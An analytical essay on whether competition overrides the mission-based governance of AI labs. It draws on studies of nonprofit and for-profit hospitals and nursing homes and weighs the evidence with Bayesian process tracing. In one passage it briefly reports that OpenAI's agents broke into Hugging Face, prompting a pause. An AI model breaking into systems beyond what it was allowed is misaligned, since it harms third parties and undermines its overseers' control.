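On 4 February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising and said it would explain its reasons if it ever changed that policy. On 9 February OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, though Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. OpenAI said advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations.

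Legal form cannot explain this split, since both companies are PBCs with a mission-based body above or on the board. OpenAI's mission also never forbade advertising, so the change is not a case of *competitive override*, however much OpenAI needed the money. Differences between the companies' customers explain more. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing, while OpenAI paid for the computing power to answer their questions. Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses, so it lost little by turning down advertisers and could promote that choice in its own commercials.

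Whether a lab puts advertisements in its chatbot seems to depend on how many people use it for free and whether the lab has another way to pay for them. A lab's existing business model is not enough to explain the choice. OpenAI relied on subscriptions when it started its advertising test, while Google, the largest advertising company, was keeping advertisements out of the Gemini app. Google could perhaps afford to wait because of its search revenue. A good test would be whether Anthropic still refused advertisements if Claude gained a huge free audience.

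The difference over open weights is older, and the labs' business models explain part of it. Meta sold advertising rather than access to its models, so it lost little by giving Llama away. OpenAI and Google did sell access, and the models they gave away were weaker than the ones they charged for. DeepSeek fits this explanation less well, because it sold access to R1 while also letting anyone download it.

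Rivals probably did influence OpenAI here. At the end of January 2025, less than two weeks after R1 came out, Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models, and that August the company released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. If competition caused this change, it pushed OpenAI towards the openness it was named for, and no part of the company's structure prevented the move.

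Business motives do not fully explain why Anthropic is the exception, since it too could have given away a weaker model than the ones it sold. Its safety policy is a better explanation. The policy requires the company to protect its more dangerous models from theft, which would be pointless if it also published their weights, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. This reasoning is weaker for a small, old model that could do little harm. Anthropic's leaders have generally been warier of open release than Meta's, and this difference in judgment fits the record better than Anthropic's trust does, since the trust neither requires nor forbids releasing weights.

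## Checking against nonprofit and for-profit firms in other industries

Five labs are too few to show how often ownership changes what a firm does under competition. American hospitals provide a much larger sample. There are thousands of them, and nonprofit, for-profit and government-owned hospitals have operated side by side for more than half a century, often in the same city. A nonprofit hospital can earn a surplus but cannot legally pay it out to the people who control it. Nursing homes have a similar mix of owners in several countries.

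### One payment for every kind of owner

In 1990 California began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan 2000) used this change to test whether nonprofits respond to money differently from for-profits. Until then, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had covered about 80% of what its patients cost a hospital. Under the new programme, hospitals where Medicaid and uninsured patients accounted for at least 25% of costs received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day they treated a Medicaid patient. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million the next year by attracting a few more poor patients.

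If the ban on paying out profits weakens the profit motive, nonprofits should have pursued this money less eagerly than for-profits. If nonprofit managers care more about the poor, they should have spent more of the money on poor patients. Duggan followed 397 hospitals from 1987 to 1995. The table shows how California's poor patients were divided among the three kinds of hospital.

| Hospitals | Medicaid patients, 1990 | Medicaid patients, 1995 | Uninsured patients, 1990 | Uninsured patients, 1995 |
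|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 45.1% | 55.8% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| For-profit | 12.4% | 14.9% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Government-owned | 42.5% | 29.3% | 37.6% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of private hospital took the newly profitable Medicaid patients and left more of the uninsured to public hospitals. After adjusting for size, services and local population, Duggan estimated that among hospitals near or above the threshold, for-profits admitted about 540 more Medicaid patients a year because of the programme. The estimate for nonprofits was about 160 higher, but the margin of error on that gap is roughly 270 either way, so there may have been no difference. Public hospitals hardly responded, probably because local governments cut their subsidies to these hospitals by about a dollar for every dollar the programme provided.

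The private hospitals mostly saved the money. For every $100 they received, nonprofits' net worth rose by $85, almost all of it in financial assets, and their spending on care did not measurably increase. For-profits' net worth rose by an estimated $100. Duggan concludes that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than for-profit ones. But for-profits received so little of the money that this comparison has a margin of error of about $100 either way, making it much less certain than the finding about nonprofits alone.

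The state changed the payment for every hospital at once, and each had reason to respond even if its neighbours did nothing. The payment was therefore a *common cause*, and the hospitals' response is not evidence of *competitive override*. There was also little sign of a charitable mission to override. In 1990, before the programme could have had much effect, 15.4% of nonprofits' patients were on Medicaid and 6.2% were uninsured, slightly less than at for-profits. Hospitals may be unusual in this respect, since they receive fewer donations and use less volunteer labour than most nonprofits.

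### Nonprofits with for-profit neighbours

To isolate the effect of rivals, Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, compared nonprofits that had many for-profit competitors with nonprofits that had few, using the same California programme. Nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded significantly more to the new payments. Differences in their finances did not explain this, and Duggan thought stronger competition probably did. Nonprofits' governing boards also varied with the local market, in a way that supported the idea that for-profit rivals make nonprofits more profit-oriented. If so, competition can affect a nonprofit's decisions by first changing who sits on its board.

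Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, asked whether rivals affect which services a hospital offers. They used annual surveys of non-rural American hospitals from 1988 to 2005, covering 45 services, and classified each service by profitability. They compared markets where for-profits had more than 15% of the business with markets where they had less than 10%, allowing for hospital size, local population, insurance and the number of competitors.

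| Service | Profitability | Difference in a nonprofit's chance of offering it where for-profits are common |
|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery | High | 4.8 percentage points higher |
| MRI scans | High | 5.8 percentage points higher |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | 5.9 percentage points lower |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | 6.0 percentage points lower |

Home care after a hospital stay provided another test because its profitability changed. It was lucrative from about 1993 to 1997, when nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit hospitals nearby were more likely than other nonprofits to offer it. After Congress cut the payments, they also withdrew from it more sharply. For-profit hospitals' services did not vary systematically with the ownership mix of nearby hospitals.

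These results suggest what the nonprofits were trying to do. A hospital that wanted to meet its whole community's needs would offer more unprofitable services where for-profits were common, because its neighbours would be neglecting them. A nonprofit that was secretly maximizing profit would offer the same services either way. Horwitz and Nichols think the results best fit a hospital that wants to provide as much good care as it can itself while breaking even.

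Suppose a nonprofit hospital uses its profit from heart surgery to pay for a psychiatric emergency unit. A for-profit hospital then opens nearby and takes half the heart patients. The nonprofit may have to close the unit, even though its directors value it as much as before. If its mission would otherwise have kept the unit open, this is *competitive override*.

The main weakness of the study is that for-profits choose where to open. They may prefer places where profitable services are already in demand, and nonprofits in those places might offer the same services even without for-profit rivals. Horwitz and Nichols tried to rule this out by looking at changes within each metropolitan area over time, but the mix of owners changed so little that the comparison gave only weak support.

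*Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011), a later study by the same researchers, found that for-profit competitors had a similar effect in rural areas. It also found that rural nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and responded less when a service became more or less profitable. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (Horwitz, 2005) examined more than 30 services at urban hospitals and found that different types of owner specialized in different services, depending on profitability. Horwitz attributed this mainly to the owners' different objectives rather than to how easily they could raise capital. So the *no effect* version of the claim fails for hospitals. For-profit competition made nonprofits somewhat more like for-profits, but differences remained.

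### Taking the competition away

If competition stops a nonprofit from pursuing its mission, the nonprofit should pursue that mission more when it has fewer rivals. Researchers have tested this because hospitals often ask competition authorities to treat nonprofit mergers leniently.

In *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, Capps, Carlton and David (2017) used California data from 2001 to 2011 and found that when competition fell, nonprofit hospitals did not provide more charity care than for-profit hospitals did. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, Simpson and Shin found that nonprofit hospitals set higher prices where they had more market power. In *Competition Among Hospitals*, Gaynor and Vogt (2003) simulated a merger of two California chains. In one county, where the merger created a near monopoly, simulated prices rose by up to 58%, and they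 would have risen almost as much if both chains had been nonprofit.

A nonprofit could spend the extra income on research or better equipment, which these results would not capture. Still, the results make it risky to assume that an organization with a mission would follow it more closely if it faced less competition. The same doubt applies to the claim by OpenAI and Anthropic that common rules would let careful labs be more careful. Such rules would remove one obstacle to caution, but they would not show that the labs' directors wanted to be more cautious.

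### What buyers cannot see

Billing is a good place to look for differences between owners, because the payer has trouble checking it. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, studied claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Certain respiratory infections are hard to tell apart from pneumonia, but a hospital received about $2,000 more for diagnosing one of them instead. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these cases billed at the most expensive rate rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofits, 23 at for-profits, and 37 at hospitals that had converted to for-profit ownership.

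All the hospitals faced the same Medicare payment rules but still behaved differently. There was some evidence that nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets were almost as likely to bill this way as for-profits. That again suggests that rivals influenced the nonprofits, or that both kinds of hospital picked up local habits. The figure for converted hospitals is harder to interpret, because buyers may have chosen hospitals whose billing had room to become more aggressive. Lawsuits and bad publicity sharply reduced the practice after 1996.

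Nursing-home residents are in an even weaker position than Medicare, because many are too frail to compare homes, complain effectively or move out. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies that compared quality by ownership. Every statistically significant measure favoured nonprofits in 40 of the studies and for-profits in three. The other 39 had mixed results or no statistically significant differences.

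Comondore and colleagues combined the results and found that nonprofits had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and that bedsores were about 9% less common in nonprofit homes. Nonprofits also did better on government inspections and the use of physical restraints, but chance could explain those differences. The researchers warned that many other factors may affect quality at any particular home.

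One such factor is that sicker people may choose different homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes two studies that tried to account for this. Researchers compared residents by how much closer they had lived to a nonprofit home than to a for-profit one, since distance affects which home people choose but should not otherwise affect their health. Across almost 14,000 American homes, residents of for-profit homes went to hospital more often, and one of the studies also found worse mobility, pain and daily functioning. The results would be misleading if nonprofits tended to be in healthier neighbourhoods.

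In other studies that Ronald and colleagues cite, some quality measures declined after homes became for-profit. They also report that overall quality is generally better in regions where public and nonprofit homes predominate, including at the for-profit homes. In mostly for-profit regions, some nonprofits behave more like their for-profit competitors. For-profit firms may therefore become more like nonprofits, or nonprofits more like for-profits, depending on which kind of owner sets the local standard.

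Evidence from Europe is mixed. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of all 10,168 German homes and found lower quality at for-profits in five of six categories. For-profits also charged about 10% less, so the lower price may explain some of the gap. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* reports no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes. Most privately run homes there operate in publicly owned buildings, which limits what an operator can change.

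Ownership matters even among firms with the same legal form. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 302 for-profit homes bought by private equity firms with 9,562 other for-profit homes. The purchases were followed by higher costs and more emergency visits and hospital stays for conditions that good routine care can often control. A table of AI labs that lists Google, Meta and xAI simply as "for-profit" could hide similar differences.

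These studies suggest that ownership matters less when firms face the same incentive and the buyer can easily see the result, and more when the buyer has to trust the seller. The pattern has exceptions. Anyone can see whether a hospital has a psychiatric emergency unit, yet different kinds of owner differ in whether they run one. Swedish nursing homes are at least as hard to judge as German ones, yet the two kinds of private owner in Sweden did not measurably differ.

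For AI labs, the pattern implies that governance structure should least affect what customers can quickly compare, such as a model's price, speed or coding ability. It should have more effect on whether a lab cuts a safety test short or leaves a known weakness unfixed. Those decisions are the hardest for outsiders to observe, so a comparison based on launch dates and published policies may underestimate how much structure matters.

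### How AI labs differ from hospitals

There are far fewer frontier labs than hospitals, which should make competition somewhat less likely to override corporate structure. A firm with few rivals can often charge well above its costs and spend the difference on things its customers would not pay for. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with fewer teams is also safer, though labs lose some of that benefit because they can see how close their rivals are. The hospital merger studies are another reason to expect little from this difference, because they found that nonprofits used their market power to raise prices.

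The need for capital makes competition more likely to override corporate structure. In Horwitz and Nichols' account, nonprofits change their services because they have to break even, and a lab with large losses faces the same problem more urgently. This applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic after its listing. An old hospital can also keep treating patients for decades, and many are slow to close even when they lose money, whereas a model can lose most of its customers within a year.

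This difference also affects the argument that only profit-seeking labs can survive at the frontier. Slightly under two-thirds of urban American hospitals were nonprofit during the period Horwitz and Nichols studied, and the shares of the three ownership types stayed fairly stable. Competition from for-profit hospitals did not eliminate the nonprofits. But the nonprofits had tax exemptions and did not have to replace their main product every few months, so their survival is weak evidence about whether a cautious lab could keep up.

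The labs' legal forms are also newer, which probably makes override more likely. Delaware has offered the PBC only since 2013, so no company there has had that form for the 18 years that Horwitz and Nichols studied. The Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership* suggests that nonprofit hospitals offer lessons for companies that try to balance financial discipline with social goals, roughly as a PBC must. It finds that nonprofit hospital systems have unusually large boards, averaging 19.8 directors. Anthropic's board has seven. A more important difference is that a PBC has shareholders. When a nonprofit hospital closes an unprofitable unit, nobody can legally take the savings as profit, but a PBC's owners gain if it drops an expensive safeguard. Anthropic's founders can resist outside shareholders, so the risk there may grow once the founders leave.

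Labs have also changed their legal forms more readily than hospitals. About 7% of the hospitals in Duggan's sample changed their type of ownership between 1987 and 1995. Ten went from nonprofit to for-profit, and nine went the other way. Among the five labs, xAI and OpenAI have both changed their legal form since 2024, and neither moved to a stricter one. New money can encourage such changes. *Ownership Change and Care Quality* (Hass, Abrahamson and Arling, 2022) reports that when Minnesota raised its payments to nursing homes in 2016 and tied the increase to quality, more homes changed hands, mostly to for-profit buyers from outside the state.

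People also agree less about AI products than about medical services. They broadly agree on what a burn unit is for, but not on how much testing makes an AI agent safe enough to sell. This disagreement makes it easier for a lab to weaken its precautions under competitive pressure. But it also makes override in the strict sense less likely, because a duty to develop AI "responsibly" forbids little until someone specifies what that requires.

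Finally, poor care in a nursing home harms its own residents, while a dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it. Customers have less reason to punish a lab for that kind of harm, so competition does less to reward precautions against it and is more likely to override the lab's corporate structure. Lawsuits and publicity can pressure firms when customers don't, as they did with hospital billing. OpenAI's pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face suggests that publicity can also pressure labs, at least when the victim is another company that notices the attack and reports it.

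## Weighing the evidence with numbers

The evidence on the labs' conduct is mixed. Anthropic named rivals when it dropped its pledge to pause, but its refusal of the Pentagon's terms fits explanations other than competition better. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, can combine such evidence. The inputs below are illustrative judgements, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. Writing them down lets readers see how each one affects the conclusion.

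### How Bayes' rule works

In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) explain the idea with a coin. Suppose a coin is either fair or rigged to land tails 75% of the time, and ten flips all come up tails. A rigged coin would do this about 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰) and a fair one about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), so the result is about 58 times as likely if the coin is rigged. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities were equally likely should now be about 98% sure that the coin is rigged (58/59).

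The same steps work for any number of explanations:

1. Give each explanation a starting probability.
2. Multiply it by the likelihood of each piece of evidence, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true.
3. Divide each result by the sum of the results, so that they add up to 100%.

Only the ratios between likelihoods matter. Halving all the likelihoods for one piece of evidence changes nothing.

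Political scientists use the rule in process tracing, the study of what caused a particular event. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, suggest equal starting probabilities as one way to avoid favouring an explanation in advance. To judge a likelihood, they advise imagining that the explanation is true and asking how surprising the evidence would be.

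The calculations below compare three possible main causes of what OpenAI and Anthropic did: *competitive override*, *common cause* and *mission-compatible conduct*. Under the last two, the labs would have acted even without rivals. Google and Meta had no mission-based restraint to override, so their conduct counts only as evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Each explanation starts with a probability of one third.

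Safety commitments and military work need separate calculations, because competition may explain one and not the other.

### Safety commitments

| | Override | Common cause | Mission-compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labs loosened commitments | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Stated reasons name rivals | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Result | 68% | 20% | 12% |

The starting probabilities are equal and cancel out, so the last row is each product divided by their sum, 0.82.

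If rivals or an outside change were pushing the labs, several of them would probably loosen their commitments between early 2025 and early 2026. The likelihood is 0.8 rather than 1 because the same pressure might have moved only one lab. If each lab was following its own mission, the changes would be less likely to come so close together. But the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have similar backgrounds and ideas, so a likelihood of 0.5 seems fair.

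Leaders who gave in to pressure from rivals would probably mention those rivals, but some would be too embarrassed, so the estimated probability is 0.7. It is 0.2 for leaders who had another reason, because they would more naturally give that reason, though some would blame rivals anyway.

The order of the changes is weak evidence either way. Anthropic wrote a competitor clause into its policy before Google or OpenAI did, but it kept its pledge to pause until ten months after OpenAI's main revision.

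### Military use

| | Override | Common cause | Mission-compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labs loosened military limits | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The mission-based labs did not move last | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One lab refused at high cost | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.048 | 0.128 | 0.144 |
| Result | 15% | 40% | 45% |

The first row is similar to the one for safety commitments. The last figure is slightly higher because the Pentagon's interest gave every lab the same opportunity at about the same time, and a shared belief in arming democracies could have led several to take it.

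If competition had to overcome a restraint, the labs with that restraint should usually have moved after the others, but they moved first and second. If structure made no difference, that would happen one time in six, or about 0.17. The table uses 0.4 for that hypothesis and 0.2 for override, which gives the same result as 0.17 and 0.08 because the ratio is the same. Override gets half the likelihood rather than a tenth because a lab that expects its rivals to move may go first.

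Anthropic's refusal is least likely if competition overrides corporate structure, since its rivals were ready to take the work. It is somewhat more likely under a common cause, because a single buyer's demand tends to move its suppliers in the same direction but leaves them free to refuse. It is most likely if the company was following a mission that permits only some military work. Even then, a probability of 0.6 is high enough, because OpenAI professed much the same limits and signed.

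### Which inputs matter

Parallel conduct does not help distinguish override from a common cause in either calculation. On its own, it leaves the two explanations equally probable, at 38% each for safety commitments and 36% each for military use. Someone who thought parallel loosening of safety commitments was 0.9 likely under override and only 0.7 likely under a common cause would still get just 43% for override and 33% for a common cause. Nearly all of the difference comes from the reasons, the order and the refusal, though the list of similar actions is what usually persuades people that competition overrides structure.

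The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Override | Common cause | Mission-compatible | Does the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety commitments, as above** | 68% | 20% | 12% | |
| Reasons name rivals, if override: 0.7 to 0.3 | 48% | 32% | 20% | No |
| Reasons name rivals, if common cause: 0.2 to 0.4 | 57% | 33% | 10% | No |
| Reasons name rivals, if common cause: 0.2 to 0.75 | 44% | 48% | 8% | Yes, common cause leads |
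| Starting probability of override: 33% to 10% | 32% | 42% | 26% | Yes, common cause leads |
| **Military use, as above** | 15% | 40% | 45% | |
| Refusal, if mission-compatible: 0.6 to 0.5 | 16% | 43% | 41% | Yes, common cause leads |
| Order, if override: 0.2 to 0.4 | 26% | 35% | 39% | No |
| Order, if override: 0.2 to 0.7 | 38% | 29% | 33% | Yes, override leads |

For safety commitments, override remains the leading explanation unless an assumption changes a lot, such as its starting probability falling below 12.5%. For military use, the top two explanations are too close to rank, but override's last place is fairly secure. It stays last even if we treat the order in which the labs moved as uninformative, perhaps because employee protests explain why Google was late.

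The contrast between the two calculations might arise because they use different kinds of evidence. The safety calculation includes no exception comparable to the refusal, and the military one includes no stated reasons. Anthropic's unilateral delays in late 2026 could serve as the exception in the safety calculation. They cost less than the refusal, so the likelihoods might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the probability of override would fall from 68% to 62%. In the military case, the labs talked about China and democracy, not American rivals. If the likelihoods for that evidence are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the probability of override would fall from 15% to 12%, so the contrast remains after both additions.

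Changing one input at a time can still hide how much the result depends on judgement. López and colleagues describe a researcher with twelve pieces of evidence, nine for one theory and three for its rival. If the researcher considers most of them strong, the combined evidence comes out 156,250 times as likely under the favoured theory as under its rival. A colleague who agrees which theory each piece supports, but considers every piece weaker, gets a ratio of about 15.

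López and colleagues therefore propose counting the pieces of evidence on each side instead of judging their strength. They treat the count as a sample from a larger pool of evidence, give every possible make-up of that pool equal weight, and ask for a ratio of at least 20. In the military case, the order and the refusal both favour common cause over override, which gives a ratio of only 7. In the safety case, only one piece separates the two explanations, which gives 3. Neither calculation is conclusive by this stricter standard, which would take at least four pieces to meet, even if they all favoured the same explanation.

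*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) goes further and argues that Bayesian process tracing, as currently practised, "introduces more bias than it corrects for". Fairfield and Charman, who favour the method, concede that the numbers involve a good deal of arbitrariness. They think the method is most useful for finding exactly where two people disagree. People who disagree about Anthropic's pledge probably disagree about whether to believe the company's explanation.

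### Counting the same evidence twice

Anthropic mentioned other developers in its policy, and Jared Kaplan mentioned them to TIME. Counting each statement separately would overstate the evidence. If a third statement of the same kind turned up and an analyst multiplied by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 three times instead of once, the probability of override would rise from 68% to 96%, even though the later statements added little information.

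The correct likelihood for a second statement is its probability given the first. Once Anthropic had settled on its explanation, its chief scientist was likely to repeat it whether or not it was true. The second statement therefore has nearly the same likelihood under all three explanations and barely changes the result. Fairfield and Charman make a similar point about an informant who confirms a newspaper story but may simply have read it.

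The competitor clauses at Google and OpenAI also do not count as further admissions that rivals caused a policy revision. OpenAI says that before using its clause it would "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". That describes what might justify a later change, not why OpenAI made the revision in which the clause appeared. The evidence about labs' reasons for their revisions comes mostly from one lab.

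Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon likewise produced a public statement, two lawsuits and a warning to investors, but it was one refusal.

### Reasons that serve the speaker

Fairfield and Charman recommend recording testimony as "this person said X", never simply as X. In their example, a president's adviser says that a pension reform passed because the president appealed to the public. The rival theory is that the president's chief of staff bribed members of congress. The adviser would probably give the same explanation even if bribery were the real cause, so the testimony is weaker evidence than it sounds.

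Kaplan's remark should be weighed the same way, because blaming rivals for a broken promise is more flattering than admitting the promise became inconvenient. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company somewhat changed its requirements when they were inconvenient. Anthropic's announcement of the new policy also gave more space to problems such as ambiguous safety tests, which have nothing to do with losing customers to a rival.

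Given this evidence, 0.2 is too low for the chance that Anthropic would have mentioned rivals even if they were not the main cause. Raising it to 0.4 for both alternatives to override makes override 52% likely, common cause 30% and mission-compatible conduct 19%. Override still leads, but it is now only about as likely as the other two combined.

Statements that hurt the speaker's case deserve more weight. For example, Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which a company inventing an excuse would have had reason to leave out.

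Claims of restraint can be self-serving too. OpenAI says that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The pause probably did cost it money, since idle researchers and chips are expensive. But OpenAI made the claim while arguing for common standards that would protect cautious labs from this disadvantage, so it had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. The length of the pause is therefore better evidence of the sacrifice than the company's description of it.

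### When several causes act together

The calculation requires mutually exclusive explanations, which Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls "exceedingly rare" in social science. Asking only whether competition or the mission explains Anthropic's decision may force a choice between two explanations that are both true.

In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) answer that careful wording solves most of the problem. Their example is whether greed or grievance causes rebellions. "Greed matters" and "grievance matters" can both be true, so they are not competing explanations. But "greed is the primary cause" does compete with "greedy leaders exploit their followers' grievances", because they explain differently how the rebellion came about.

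The safety calculation omits an explanation of this kind. Anthropic may have dropped its pledge because of its rivals, and its structure would not have prevented this if its directors sincerely thought that pausing alone would do more harm than good. That would be a permitted response to rivals. It differs from override because competition would not have overridden any constraint, and from the third explanation because the lab would have kept the pledge if it had no rivals.

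Fairfield and Charman say that anyone who thinks of a new explanation must start again with new starting probabilities. With four explanations at 25% each, and the revised 0.4 for reasons, the result is:

| Explanation | Labs loosened commitments | Reasons name rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive override | 0.8 | 0.7 | 34% |
| Permitted response to rivals | 0.8 | 0.7 | 34% |
| Common cause | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
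| Mission-compatible conduct | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% |

The first two explanations tie because they make both pieces of evidence equally likely. As Bennett and colleagues note, such evidence cannot distinguish between them, so an analyst has to look for other evidence. Explanations in which rivals mattered now have two-thirds of the probability, partly because they started with half. Only half of that two-thirds supports the claim that competition overrode structure.

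An earlier policy change at Anthropic also favours the permitted response. In October 2024, sixteen months before it dropped the pledge, the company gave itself the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. We would expect this from leaders who did not think their purpose required them to pause alone, and it would be somewhat more surprising if the structure stood in the way. A trustee's recorded objection would be much stronger evidence in the other direction.

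The military calculation has a similar gap. Fear of China may have increased the Pentagon's demand, and the labs may then have competed to meet it. The figures of 40% for common cause and 15% for override would not account for both causes acting together, with fear of China moving the labs toward military work and competition determining how fast they went.

### Product releases

There is too little evidence on reasoning models and agents to justify numbers. The labs released similar products within months of one another, but either a race or a shared technical advance could explain that. The mission-based labs often went first, which would count against override if their structures had required them to wait. Nothing in those structures did, so it is unclear what competition would have overridden. Altman's remark about bringing releases forward after DeepSeek's R1 is too vague to clarify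 this.

The dates also depend on what counts as a release, as with Google's computer-use agents. An analyst who honestly estimated how likely such evidence is under each explanation would give nearly the same figure for all of them, so the resulting probabilities would be roughly the ones the analyst started with. Presenting them as percentages would make those starting assumptions look like a finding.

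A delayed product is more informative than another quick launch, and OpenAI has delayed one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow releases. It adds that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may oversee such decisions, but OpenAI does not say who made this one. If the committee insisted on the delay, OpenAI's structure affected the release date. If managers decided alone after a summer of security accidents, an ordinary company might have done the same.
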